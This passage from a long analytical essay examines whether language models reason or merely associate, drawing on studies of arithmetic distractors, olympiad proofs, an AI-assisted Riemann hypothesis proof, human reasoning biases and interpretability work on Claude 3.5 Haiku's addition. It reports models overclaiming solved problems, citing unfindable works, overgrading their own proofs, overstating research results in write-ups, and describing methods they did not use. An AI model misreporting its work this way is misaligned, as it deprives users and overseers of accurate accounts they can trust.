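These criticisms do not overturn the NoOp result. Ivanova and colleagues found that drop significant for every model, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post on tests from March 2026, objects instead that many of the added statements may have been relevant. Apple, where most of the original team worked, never released the NoOp problems, so the post's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write similar statements for 945 problems. They gave these to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found almost exactly the drop the original paper reported. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the statements truly irrelevant.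 On those problems the models lost at most two percentage points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so improvements in the models can't fully explain the difference. The choice of statements must account for much of it. Some of the rejected statements clearly change the problem, such as a remark that officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers.

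But GPT-5.5 also rejected a remark that the same bags had held 8 kilograms each *last season*, which a careful reader would ignore. A model that screens out ambiguous statements may also remove the ones that tend to mislead models, which would make the remaining test easy. A second screening by Claude Opus 4.6 partly addresses this concern, since it kept 36% of the statements instead of 12% and led to the same result. However, the second judge was also a model, and with only 117 problems in the stricter set, a real drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

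The post concludes that the models were making a reasonable inference, since people rarely mention a fact in a problem unless it is relevant. This is plausible for many of the statements, but it does little to justify the mistake in the kiwi problem, which asks only how many kiwis Oliver has.

### Correct answers and failing proofs

On harder problems, a correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. In early 2025 the best reasoning models matched top human contestants in competitions that mark only the final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 such models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Testing began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models tested could not have trained on them. Each model tried every problem four times, and experienced olympiad contestants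 marked the proofs out of a total of 42 points.

The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, or 30%. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but these models almost always claimed to have solved it. The only exceptions Petrov and colleagues mention are two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

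Many of the failed proofs looked like real ones. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the markers could not find, and did so in all four of its attempts at the sixth problem. In other proofs, models checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held.

Petrov and colleagues attribute some of this to reinforcement learning that rewards a boxed final answer. On the fifth problem, QwQ-32B correctly derived that every even number satisfies the condition, then put only 2 in the box.

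Language models also overrated the proofs. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to mark the proofs. Human markers had given o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points on average, but o3-mini gave them 19.5.

The spring scores accurately described those models' proofs, but they soon proved a poor guide to what the approach could achieve. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites that announcement and a paper whose title describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as capable of winning gold. A model of that name had scored about 25% in Petrov and colleagues' test.

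### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who specialize in formal proof, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that by October 2026 AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". They were writing partly to warn against rushing to formalize everything with AI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls the most popular proof language among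 mathematicians.

Alpöge contributed substantially to the proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do when an expert guides part of the work.

A proof checker takes a theorem and a proof with every step written out in a formal language. It applies fixed logical rules to check that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

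A proof checker cannot confirm that the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives the example of a short piece of Lean that seems to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that in October OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-proved results, and that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

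This gap was easy to close for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after its release. By then, two separate tools had confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Several independent checkers had also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

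Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate checks and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, a team at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright.

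### Recall, search and reasoning

Familiar wording can't account for this result, because there was no earlier proof for a model to remember. A long proof also leaves very little room for steps that merely sound right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. One of the checkers Rubinstein used went through 1,484,729 separate definitions and results.

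However, a model with access to a checker doesn't have to get every step right the first time, because it can discard each faulty step and try again. At 99% accuracy, it would need only about 1,010 attempts to complete the 1,000 steps. A model could therefore produce a flawless proof by guessing steps from association and keeping those that pass.

The reply explains how a fallible model can produce a proof without errors, but not how it chooses which steps to take. Most valid steps lead nowhere useful, and a checker that rejects bad steps can't identify which intermediate results are worth proving. Alpöge made some of the good choices here. Still, it is hard to see how Claude could have gone beyond its guide near the end without keeping track of what it had proved and what it still had to prove.

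The general claim that models use association instead of reasoning therefore does not hold, unless even this proof counts as imitation, in which case the claim can't be tested.

The mathematical results do not refute a narrower version of the claim. A program can check a formal proof but not advice about errands, so mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, still made mistakes on the paired everyday questions, and a proof about prime numbers is not evidence that its successors have stopped making them.

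### Justifications that need no trust

The Riemann proof is correct, although nobody could read all 17 million lines of it, whereas the failed olympiad proofs were readable and confidently written but wrong. Because a proof is an argument and not a report of how it was found, its correctness doesn't depend on whether its steps resemble the way Claude and Alpöge found it. They may have relied on analogy, luck or hundreds of abandoned attempts. Human mathematicians also leave their false starts out of published proofs.

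Readers of an experiment's write-up have to trust that the researcher ran the tests described and didn't leave out the ones that failed, because they can't check this from the text alone.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which answers "not yet", describes a case where that trust would have been misplaced. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. The human method lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

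Epoch AI could recognize the exaggeration because it could compare the models' accounts with a measured gain. Open-ended research often has no such figure. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a study in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. Rerunning an agent's code can show whether it produces the reported numbers, but deciding whether those numbers answer the research question still took people who had worked on it.

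## People and models on the same everyday problems

Saying that models use associations *instead of* contextual reasoning implies a comparison with people, so the claim also depends on how people reason. Everyday questions are better for this comparison than theorems, which few people can prove.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* makes the most detailed case for a deep difference between people and models. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers on the news study, wrote it with Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc. They divide judgement into seven stages and contrast the two at each. The table's last column gives the support they cite for their description of models.

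| Contrast | People | Models | Support cited for the models' side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from their senses and the social situation | start from text | tests of detecting sarcasm |
| Parsing | see objects, people and intentions | cut text into tokens | tests of errors that this cutting causes |
| Experience | draw on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | draw on which words occur together | tests of intuitive physics, reading minds and figurative language |
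| Causal reasoning | use causal models and imagine alternatives | rely on correlations | tests on unfamiliar causal relations |
| Motivation | have emotions and goals | have only tendencies that training adjusts | description of the architecture and training |
| Metacognition | notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | cannot monitor uncertainty and must answer | description of the architecture, and proofs that some false statements are unavoidable |
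| Value | judge by their values and bear the consequences | predict text with nothing at stake | description of the architecture |

The claimed differences between people and models in grounding, parsing, experience and causal reasoning therefore have some experimental support. But the experiments mostly show that models make certain mistakes, and the explanation of those mistakes still comes from the models' architecture. For example, the three researchers cite a large drop in accuracy when models met unseen or hypothetical causal relations, and they take it as a strong sign that models do not build causal models. They do not report how people did on the same problems, so the drop is evidence about models but does not establish a difference between models and people.

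The claims about motivation and value depend on what a model is, and few people would dispute that a model has no livelihood to lose. The claim about contextual reasoning is that a model's answers ignore the relevant facts, which doesn't follow from its having no livelihood.

The claim about metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, is the most doubtful of the seven. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that "I'm not sure" is only a phrase a model produces. The proofs they cite don't settle this, because a system that can't avoid mistakes can still carry information about which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Kawada and Kellis found roughly this kind of information in both models they examined, though only one model used it.

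The human side of the table mostly describes people at their best. Quattrociocchi writes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that people check a headline against known facts and past events, and that models match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". Yet the 50 Italian participants in the news study approved unreliable sites about as often as reliable ones. People also rely on surface cues when they judge models. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency and form, and let well-written wrong answers pass.

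### Soup on the stove, soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, agree that models match patterns, but they dispute Quattrociocchi's claim that people do something different.

People and models filled in a blank in short everyday scenes by choosing between two options. In one scene, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. In another, the soup is on the *table* when Ali turns on the stove, so the heat doesn't reach it and it should get colder.

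People chose "warmer" for the soup on the stove 85% of the time, which is right. For the soup on the table, only 31% chose "colder". The other 69% chose "warmer", so moving the soup off the stove barely changed what people said. The selectivity measure from the car wash research comes to

S = 0.85 − 0.69 = 0.16

The raters who helped select the CORE-100 questions scored 0.87 on those.

Studdiford and Lupyan also asked the question in reverse. They told people that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, then asked where the soup was, and 95% correctly chose the table. People knew that a stove does not heat soup on a table, but most of them did not use that knowledge when they had to predict the outcome.

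A reader might object that the question is misleading. People who mention a stove in a story about soup usually mean that somebody is about to heat the soup, so a participant could fairly assume this. The LessWrong post about irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems defends models on the same grounds. A reader who accepts this defence for people here should also accept it for models on similar questions.

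Results for single questions also need some caution. Each of the 142 participants answered 55 of the 433 questions, so each question got about 18 answers, and the figure for any one question could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. When Ali bumps a table with a glass on it, the expected answer is that the glass breaks. A quarter of people said it doesn't, which seems at least as sensible.

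### How closely the errors match

People averaged 71% over the whole test, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Most of the 46 models were smaller ones with public weights, and the best of those, Gemma 4 31B, did about as well as people.

People and models tended to find the same kinds of questions hard. Both did well when an action changed something and worse when it left things unchanged. People got 92% right when an object's state changed and 79% when it didn't. Both also had trouble with compass directions. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, but many people and models answered "south". They did slightly better when the landmark was a city, perhaps because a city brings a map to mind.

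Studdiford and Lupyan split the questions into 11 categories, each with a version that asks for the outcome and one that asks for the cause. Across these 22 groups, the scores of Gemma 4 12B correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. They featured this model because it resembled people most, although its accuracy was only 61%. The match was weaker on individual questions, but it held across the 42 models with public weights and remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were.

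On the soup question, Gemma 3 27B matched people only in part. Like them, it got the stove version right and the table version badly wrong. But it also got the backwards version wrong, which people answered almost perfectly.

Two groups can correlate highly without thinking the same way, because some questions take more steps and any solver might do worse on those. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on the questions that people got wrong more often, even though it usually reached the right answer itself. This suggests that the correlation between people and models partly reflects which questions are hard.

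A follow-up with 96 questions isolated the effect of content better by changing only the object in a fixed sentence. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma 4 12B's scores on these questions correlated moderately with people's (0.40).

Studdiford and Lupyan treat the choice of object as irrelevant because neither the drink nor the stew is on the stove, but the object does change what Ali is probably doing. People cook stew on stoves and often make coffee some other way, so a stove that comes on near a stew suggests that somebody is about to heat the stew. On this reading, the participants did use context, but they relied on what usually happens in kitchens and gave too little weight to where the stew was.

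Carelessness is another possible explanation. The participants were paid online workers, and Studdiford and Lupyan excluded 20 people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. They also looked for a separate cluster of participants who might have been chatbots because their answers were suspiciously close to a model's, and found none.

They then tested a second group and repeated questions that people had got wrong. An error the first time made an error the second time more likely by a factor of 3.84, and people wrote justifications for their wrong answers. However, the paper gives the group's size as 70 in one place and 49 in another, and it describes repeating only the questions people had missed, so it is unclear what comparison the factor is based on. Still, the retest is evidence against inattention, because people guessing at random would not keep choosing the same wrong answer.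 It doesn't show that every repeated answer was a failure of reasoning, since people who had understood the question differently from the researchers would also repeat their answers.

### Disabling parts of the model

Researchers can switch off parts of a model's reasoning to find out how it reaches these answers, which they cannot do with a person.

Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the model components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They wrote six edited versions of each question. Three changed the structure, and therefore the right answer, for example by replacing "north" with "south". The other three changed only the content, for example by replacing "painting" with "statue", which kept the right answer the same.

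They then ran the original question through the model while replacing one head's activity with its activity on an edited version, and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. They classed a head as content-sensitive if the content edits moved the preference more, and as sensitive to abstract structure if the structural edits did. The models had heads of both types.

Finally, Studdiford and Lupyan disabled increasing numbers of heads by setting the heads' output to zero. In Gemma 4 12B, disabling content-sensitive heads quickly made the answers less like people's. The correlation with human accuracy was about 0.2 lower than after disabling structure-sensitive or randomly chosen heads. Across 15 models, it was 0.12 to 0.14 lower. They conclude that models resemble people *because* they match patterns.

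The experiment shows that content-sensitive heads matter more for human-like answers than random heads do, but it is less certain that they matter for those answers in particular. Disabling them also reduced the models' accuracy more, which would happen if these heads were important to everything the model does. They tend to sit in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt all later processing, and the random heads did not come from matching layers. Comparing them with equally early heads would help test whether their effect is specific to human-like answers.

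Sensitivity to content also doesn't imply shallow reasoning. Any system that reasons about soup has to register that the object is soup, and understanding the scene includes knowing what soup is like. The finding is evidence against a model that reduces each question to an abstract form and solves that, but there are other ways to reason.

The paper's subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms" in human and model reasoning, but the evidence for people is indirect. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and disabling heads in a network provides no direct evidence about neurons in a brain. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract structure, since the person who misplaces the painting can also reconsider and notice the mistake. Their results concern what people do when they answer quickly.

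The most accurate models resembled people less, because they avoided common human errors. So the argument that models and people reason alike is weakest for the models most people would want to use. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models are still matching patterns, and that training taught them which abstractions suit a task. They did not examine the internal workings of the strongest models, so this remains a guess.

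### Cards and syllogisms

Psychologists knew long before language models that the subject of a problem affects how well people reason about it. In 1968 Peter Wason published a puzzle with four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that need turning over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other.

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side is not a 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side is a D. The 3 card can't break the rule whatever is on its back, because the rule does not say that *only* D cards have a 3. Most people correctly choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

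People do far better when the rule is familiar. Suppose each card stands for a person in a bar, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

A related effect, belief bias, appears when people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. People often accept the argument that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. It is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", the conclusion becomes that some students are professors, and people are much less likely to accept an argument of the same invalid form. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments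 with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new versions of both tests and gave them to people and to older models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the syllogisms, people and every model were more accurate when the right answer matched what people already believe. McKenna and colleagues found the same error in models that treated known facts as though they followed from random premises.

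On the card task, participants had to choose exactly two cards, so random guessing would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than chance, even after the researchers offered a bonus. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. They also did better on realistic rules, though for two of the five models the difference between realistic and other rules was only marginally significant.

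People and models differed more in their errors than in their scores. People tended to pick the two cards that the rule names. The models did this less often and were more likely to choose a card to which the rule doesn't apply, such as the F. This is some evidence against a shared process, though changing the scoring method made the models' mistakes more like people's in some cases.

Lampinen and colleagues also measured a model's confidence as the gap in probability between its top answer and its next best. Models tended to be more confident when they were right. On the syllogisms and a simpler inference task, they also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. These results suggest that a model has some information about its own reliability, but they don't show that it can report that information.

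Models may have these content effects because they copy the mistakes of the people who wrote their training text. Or, like people, they may learn from a world in which most conclusions that people state are believable, so relying on belief usually works. Copying seems a poor explanation for the soup example, since hardly anybody writes that soup on a table warms up when someone turns on a stove. A proper test would be to change the training text and check whether the effects change with it.

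These results make it hard to treat a content effect as proof that a system isn't reasoning, because the same argument would show that people don't reason either. The errors still make a model less useful, even if a hurried person might give the same bad advice about a car wash.

### The reasons people give

The news study treated the models' stated reasons with some suspicion, which applies to people's stated reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their answers. They proposed that a person asked for a reason infers what would plausibly have caused the response, much as an observer would.

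Their best-known experiment used four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*. When asked why, they described differences they believed they had noticed, and nobody mentioned position.

This is confabulation, and the researchers could recognize it only because they knew what had influenced the choices.

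In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote that the article named in their title was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, yet no experimental programme was continuing its work. Their own method, described in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), was to show people pairs of photographs of faces and ask which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

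People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made. The British Psychological Society reported that these explanations were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those people gave for their real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

The effect extends beyond faces to food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just tried, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

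Wu had fifty people compare pairs of chatbot answers and pick the better one, as paid raters do to produce the data for preference tuning of models. On 200 trials, the next page showed the other answer as the one they had picked, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, had picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

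Some justifications in that experiment were invented to fit the swapped answer. Others fit the person's original answer, which suggests that the real reason persisted even though the person didn't object to the swap. Still others were too vague to match either answer.

Wu tried something similar on 15 models. Each model chose an answer and gave reasons, and was then told calmly that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted this false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, and the worst accepted it 33% of the time. But unlike the people, who had to rely on memory, the models could reread their earlier replies. When the first reply gave a choice without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

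A model can also fail to report that its own words were changed. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in the output of 19 models while they were writing. The text that followed became less predictable to every model, so the swap affected their internal probabilities. Almost none of the replies said that a word had been changed, and some blamed a typo or a mistake in the user's question.

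### Do people lack access to their reasons?

Choice blindness shows that people can give convincing reasons for a choice they never made, but not that they invent their reasons when nobody has tricked them. A listener can't tell real explanations from false ones by how they sound, but the real ones may still come from memory and the false ones from guesswork.

Some participants might have noticed a swap and been too polite to mention it. Petter Johansson, who led the photograph study, said interviews afterwards ruled this out. Wu is more cautious, citing work on pupil size that suggests some people register a swap without reporting it.

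*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. One way to develop the point is to imagine a shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt softer. If being last in the row made it feel softer, she has still given the reason she acted on. She lacks an explanation of why it felt softer, but it is not obvious that introspection should supply one.

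The same distinction is useful for models. A model may correctly cite the short distance as its reason for recommending walking but be unable to identify what in its training gave distance so much weight.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also criticized the statistics in several of the supporting studies, and a reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that people did have access to what had influenced them. A later review, *Self-Knowledge*, uses the milder wording that people "do not have full access" to their mental processes. This claim is easier to defend, and it leaves open which processes people can report and when.

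How reliable such reports are seems to depend partly on timing. Other psychologists have defended reports that people give while still working on a problem, when the steps are fresh in mind. People forget and invent a good deal when they give their accounts afterwards. Even a report made at the time can leave out something the person never noticed, such as the position of the stockings.

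## Inside the model: how it adds two numbers and how it says it does

Johansson and colleagues could tell that people's explanations were invented because the researchers had swapped the photographs. With a language model, researchers can also look directly for the cause of an answer, since they can record every number the network computes to produce it, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They traced how it adds 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described a different method.

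### Turning a network into a diagram

A model keeps an internal state for each token of the text, a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention heads, the components that Studdiford and Lupyan disabled, copy information from one token's list to another's. In "36+59=", they bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, where the model has to produce its answer. Blocks of artificial neurons, called MLP layers, then process each token's list separately.

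Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Anthropic team found them by training a second network to imitate Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features. The training penalized this network for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a *replacement model*, which does roughly what the original does but has parts that people can label.

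The imitation is far from perfect. In a smaller test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms to make up the difference, and hold the attention heads to the pattern they followed in the original. After that, the input to any feature is a plain sum, in which each earlier feature contributes

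contribution = its activity × the strength of its connection

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, leading from the words of the prompt to the answer. The researchers remove the graph's minor parts, which leaves about a tenth of all its parts and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand.

The result is still only a hypothesis about Haiku, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. They give most weight to changes in the answer, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement with the graph inside the network.

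The researchers estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. The examples are good evidence that a mechanism exists in this model, but they give little indication of how common it is.

### Two routes to 95

Haiku gives the answer straight after the equals sign, without writing any steps. In the graph, the calculation runs along two main paths at once:

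| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Feature for the 59 | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
| Feature that combines the two numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Feature for the sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough alone, but together they determine the answer. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the rough estimate picks out the right one as long as it is off by less than five. Here it is off by three. The method needs no separate step for carrying, because the rough estimate already includes the extra ten.

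The combining features work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues show that the network needs some such step. A feature switches on when its total input is positive. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" took its input directly from the two numbers, with a contribution u from the first and v from the second. It would have to be on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3:

u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0

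It would also have to be off for 1 + 3 and for 2 + 4:

u(1) + v(3) ≤ 0 and u(2) + v(4) ≤ 0

Adding the first two conditions makes u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) positive, but adding the other two makes the same total zero or negative. No feature can therefore meet all four conditions, so the model needs an intermediate step between the numbers and their sum.

The results of the interventions largely matched the graph. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path failed, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. The exact wrong answers are harder to interpret. 98 ends in the same digit as 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 produced 91, when 6 + 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against giving these digits much weight.

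### The method Haiku described

When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the different wording of the question had not made the model switch to the school method.

The reply is partly right. Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9, using something like a memorized table, as people do. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the one. The answer of 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 39 + 59 also requires it. Better evidence against it is that damaging the last-digit path left the rough path mostly unharmed, whereas in written addition people can't finish the tens before they add the ones. The graph leaves out part of the computation, so a carrying step could still exist somewhere, but the traced paths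 produce the answer without one.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and people who explain addition describe carrying. Its internal method of adding came from small adjustments that made correct answers more probable, and no text describes that method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents this account only as a possibility. It is plausible, since ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble good ones and has no way to check them against the network. Researchers could test it by training a model on text that explains addition by estimating, then seeing whether its explanations change while its method stays the same.

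The account also resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people arrive at the reasons they give. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to know whether the pupil can justify the answer, and Haiku's reply does justify it. The reply fails only as a report of how Haiku got the answer, and it might have been accurate if Haiku had written the same steps *before* answering.

If models' reports are inaccurate because nothing in training rewards accuracy, researchers could try rewarding it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether a model can learn to describe its own internal states, and whether its access to them lets it do this better than a different model trained to describe those same states.

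Haiku has some usable information about itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features that make it decline to answer by default, and other features that turn this default off when a name is familiar. When they intervened on these features, the model said that Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays chess. This is a crude sort of self-monitoring, and it may amount to guessing from a name's familiarity, but it is more than Quattrociocchi and his co-authors allow.

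### Rules of thumb or an algorithm?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found piecemeal arithmetic in openly released models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they studied two Llama 3 models and two older ones, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

Each heuristic is a narrow rule that a neuron applies. For example, when Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, a neuron that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to features such as an even first number or a particular last digit. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the most likely answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of those neurons to a recognizable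 rule.

When Nikankin and colleagues then removed the neurons for one type of rule at a time, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Removing the neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular sum did far more harm than removing the same number of other neurons. The rules also explain some mistakes. Plenty of rules applied to the sums that the model got wrong, but together they favoured the right answer slightly less strongly than in the sums it got right.

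Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, see more order in the same kind of model. They looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. While Llama 3 8B was adding 347 + 231 (578), they replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512 (773). The answer became 573, so only the last digit changed, to match that of the second sum.

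The swap didn't always work. In their main test, it produced the intended answer for 51% of sums when they swapped the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds, and the rates were lower in the larger Llama 3 70B. They also chose sums that need no carrying, so each digit of the answer can be worked out independently, whereas in 36 + 59 the tens digit depends on a carry from the units. They report that sums with carrying use the same mechanisms.

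The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to a 7 and a 1 in the units place implements a narrow rule and is also part of a digit-by-digit method. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules in Haiku, but could also see how the rules feed into one another, and they propose calling the heuristics a "graph" instead of a "bag". The parts may be better organized in some models than in others. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention moves information and the MLP layers combine it, while models that do poorly lack this clear division of labour.

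This procedure can reasonably be called an algorithm, even if part of it is approximate, because it combines stored facts to answer new questions. Each rule on its own is an association. The rule "ends in 6 plus ends in 9 gives 5" doesn't explain why the answer ends in 5. The addition table that children memorize doesn't explain its answers either, yet we still say that a child who uses it can add. A table of 100 pairs of digits gives the last digit of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and with a good enough estimate of the sum's size, it gives the whole answer.

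The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature also differs from the *lexical* association in the original claim, because it doesn't depend on particular words. It is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ended. It is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicts the year 1995. The citation contains neither a plus sign nor 1959, the year that has to be added to the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998.

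A collection of rules doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Someone who carries correctly will get any sum right, however long, but a model whose rules give too little weight to the right answer will produce a wrong one with no sign of the error. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that fixing this may take fundamental changes to training or design. That seems too pessimistic for models that can write out their working or use a calculator, though it may hold for answers given in one step.

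### The capital of the state containing Dallas

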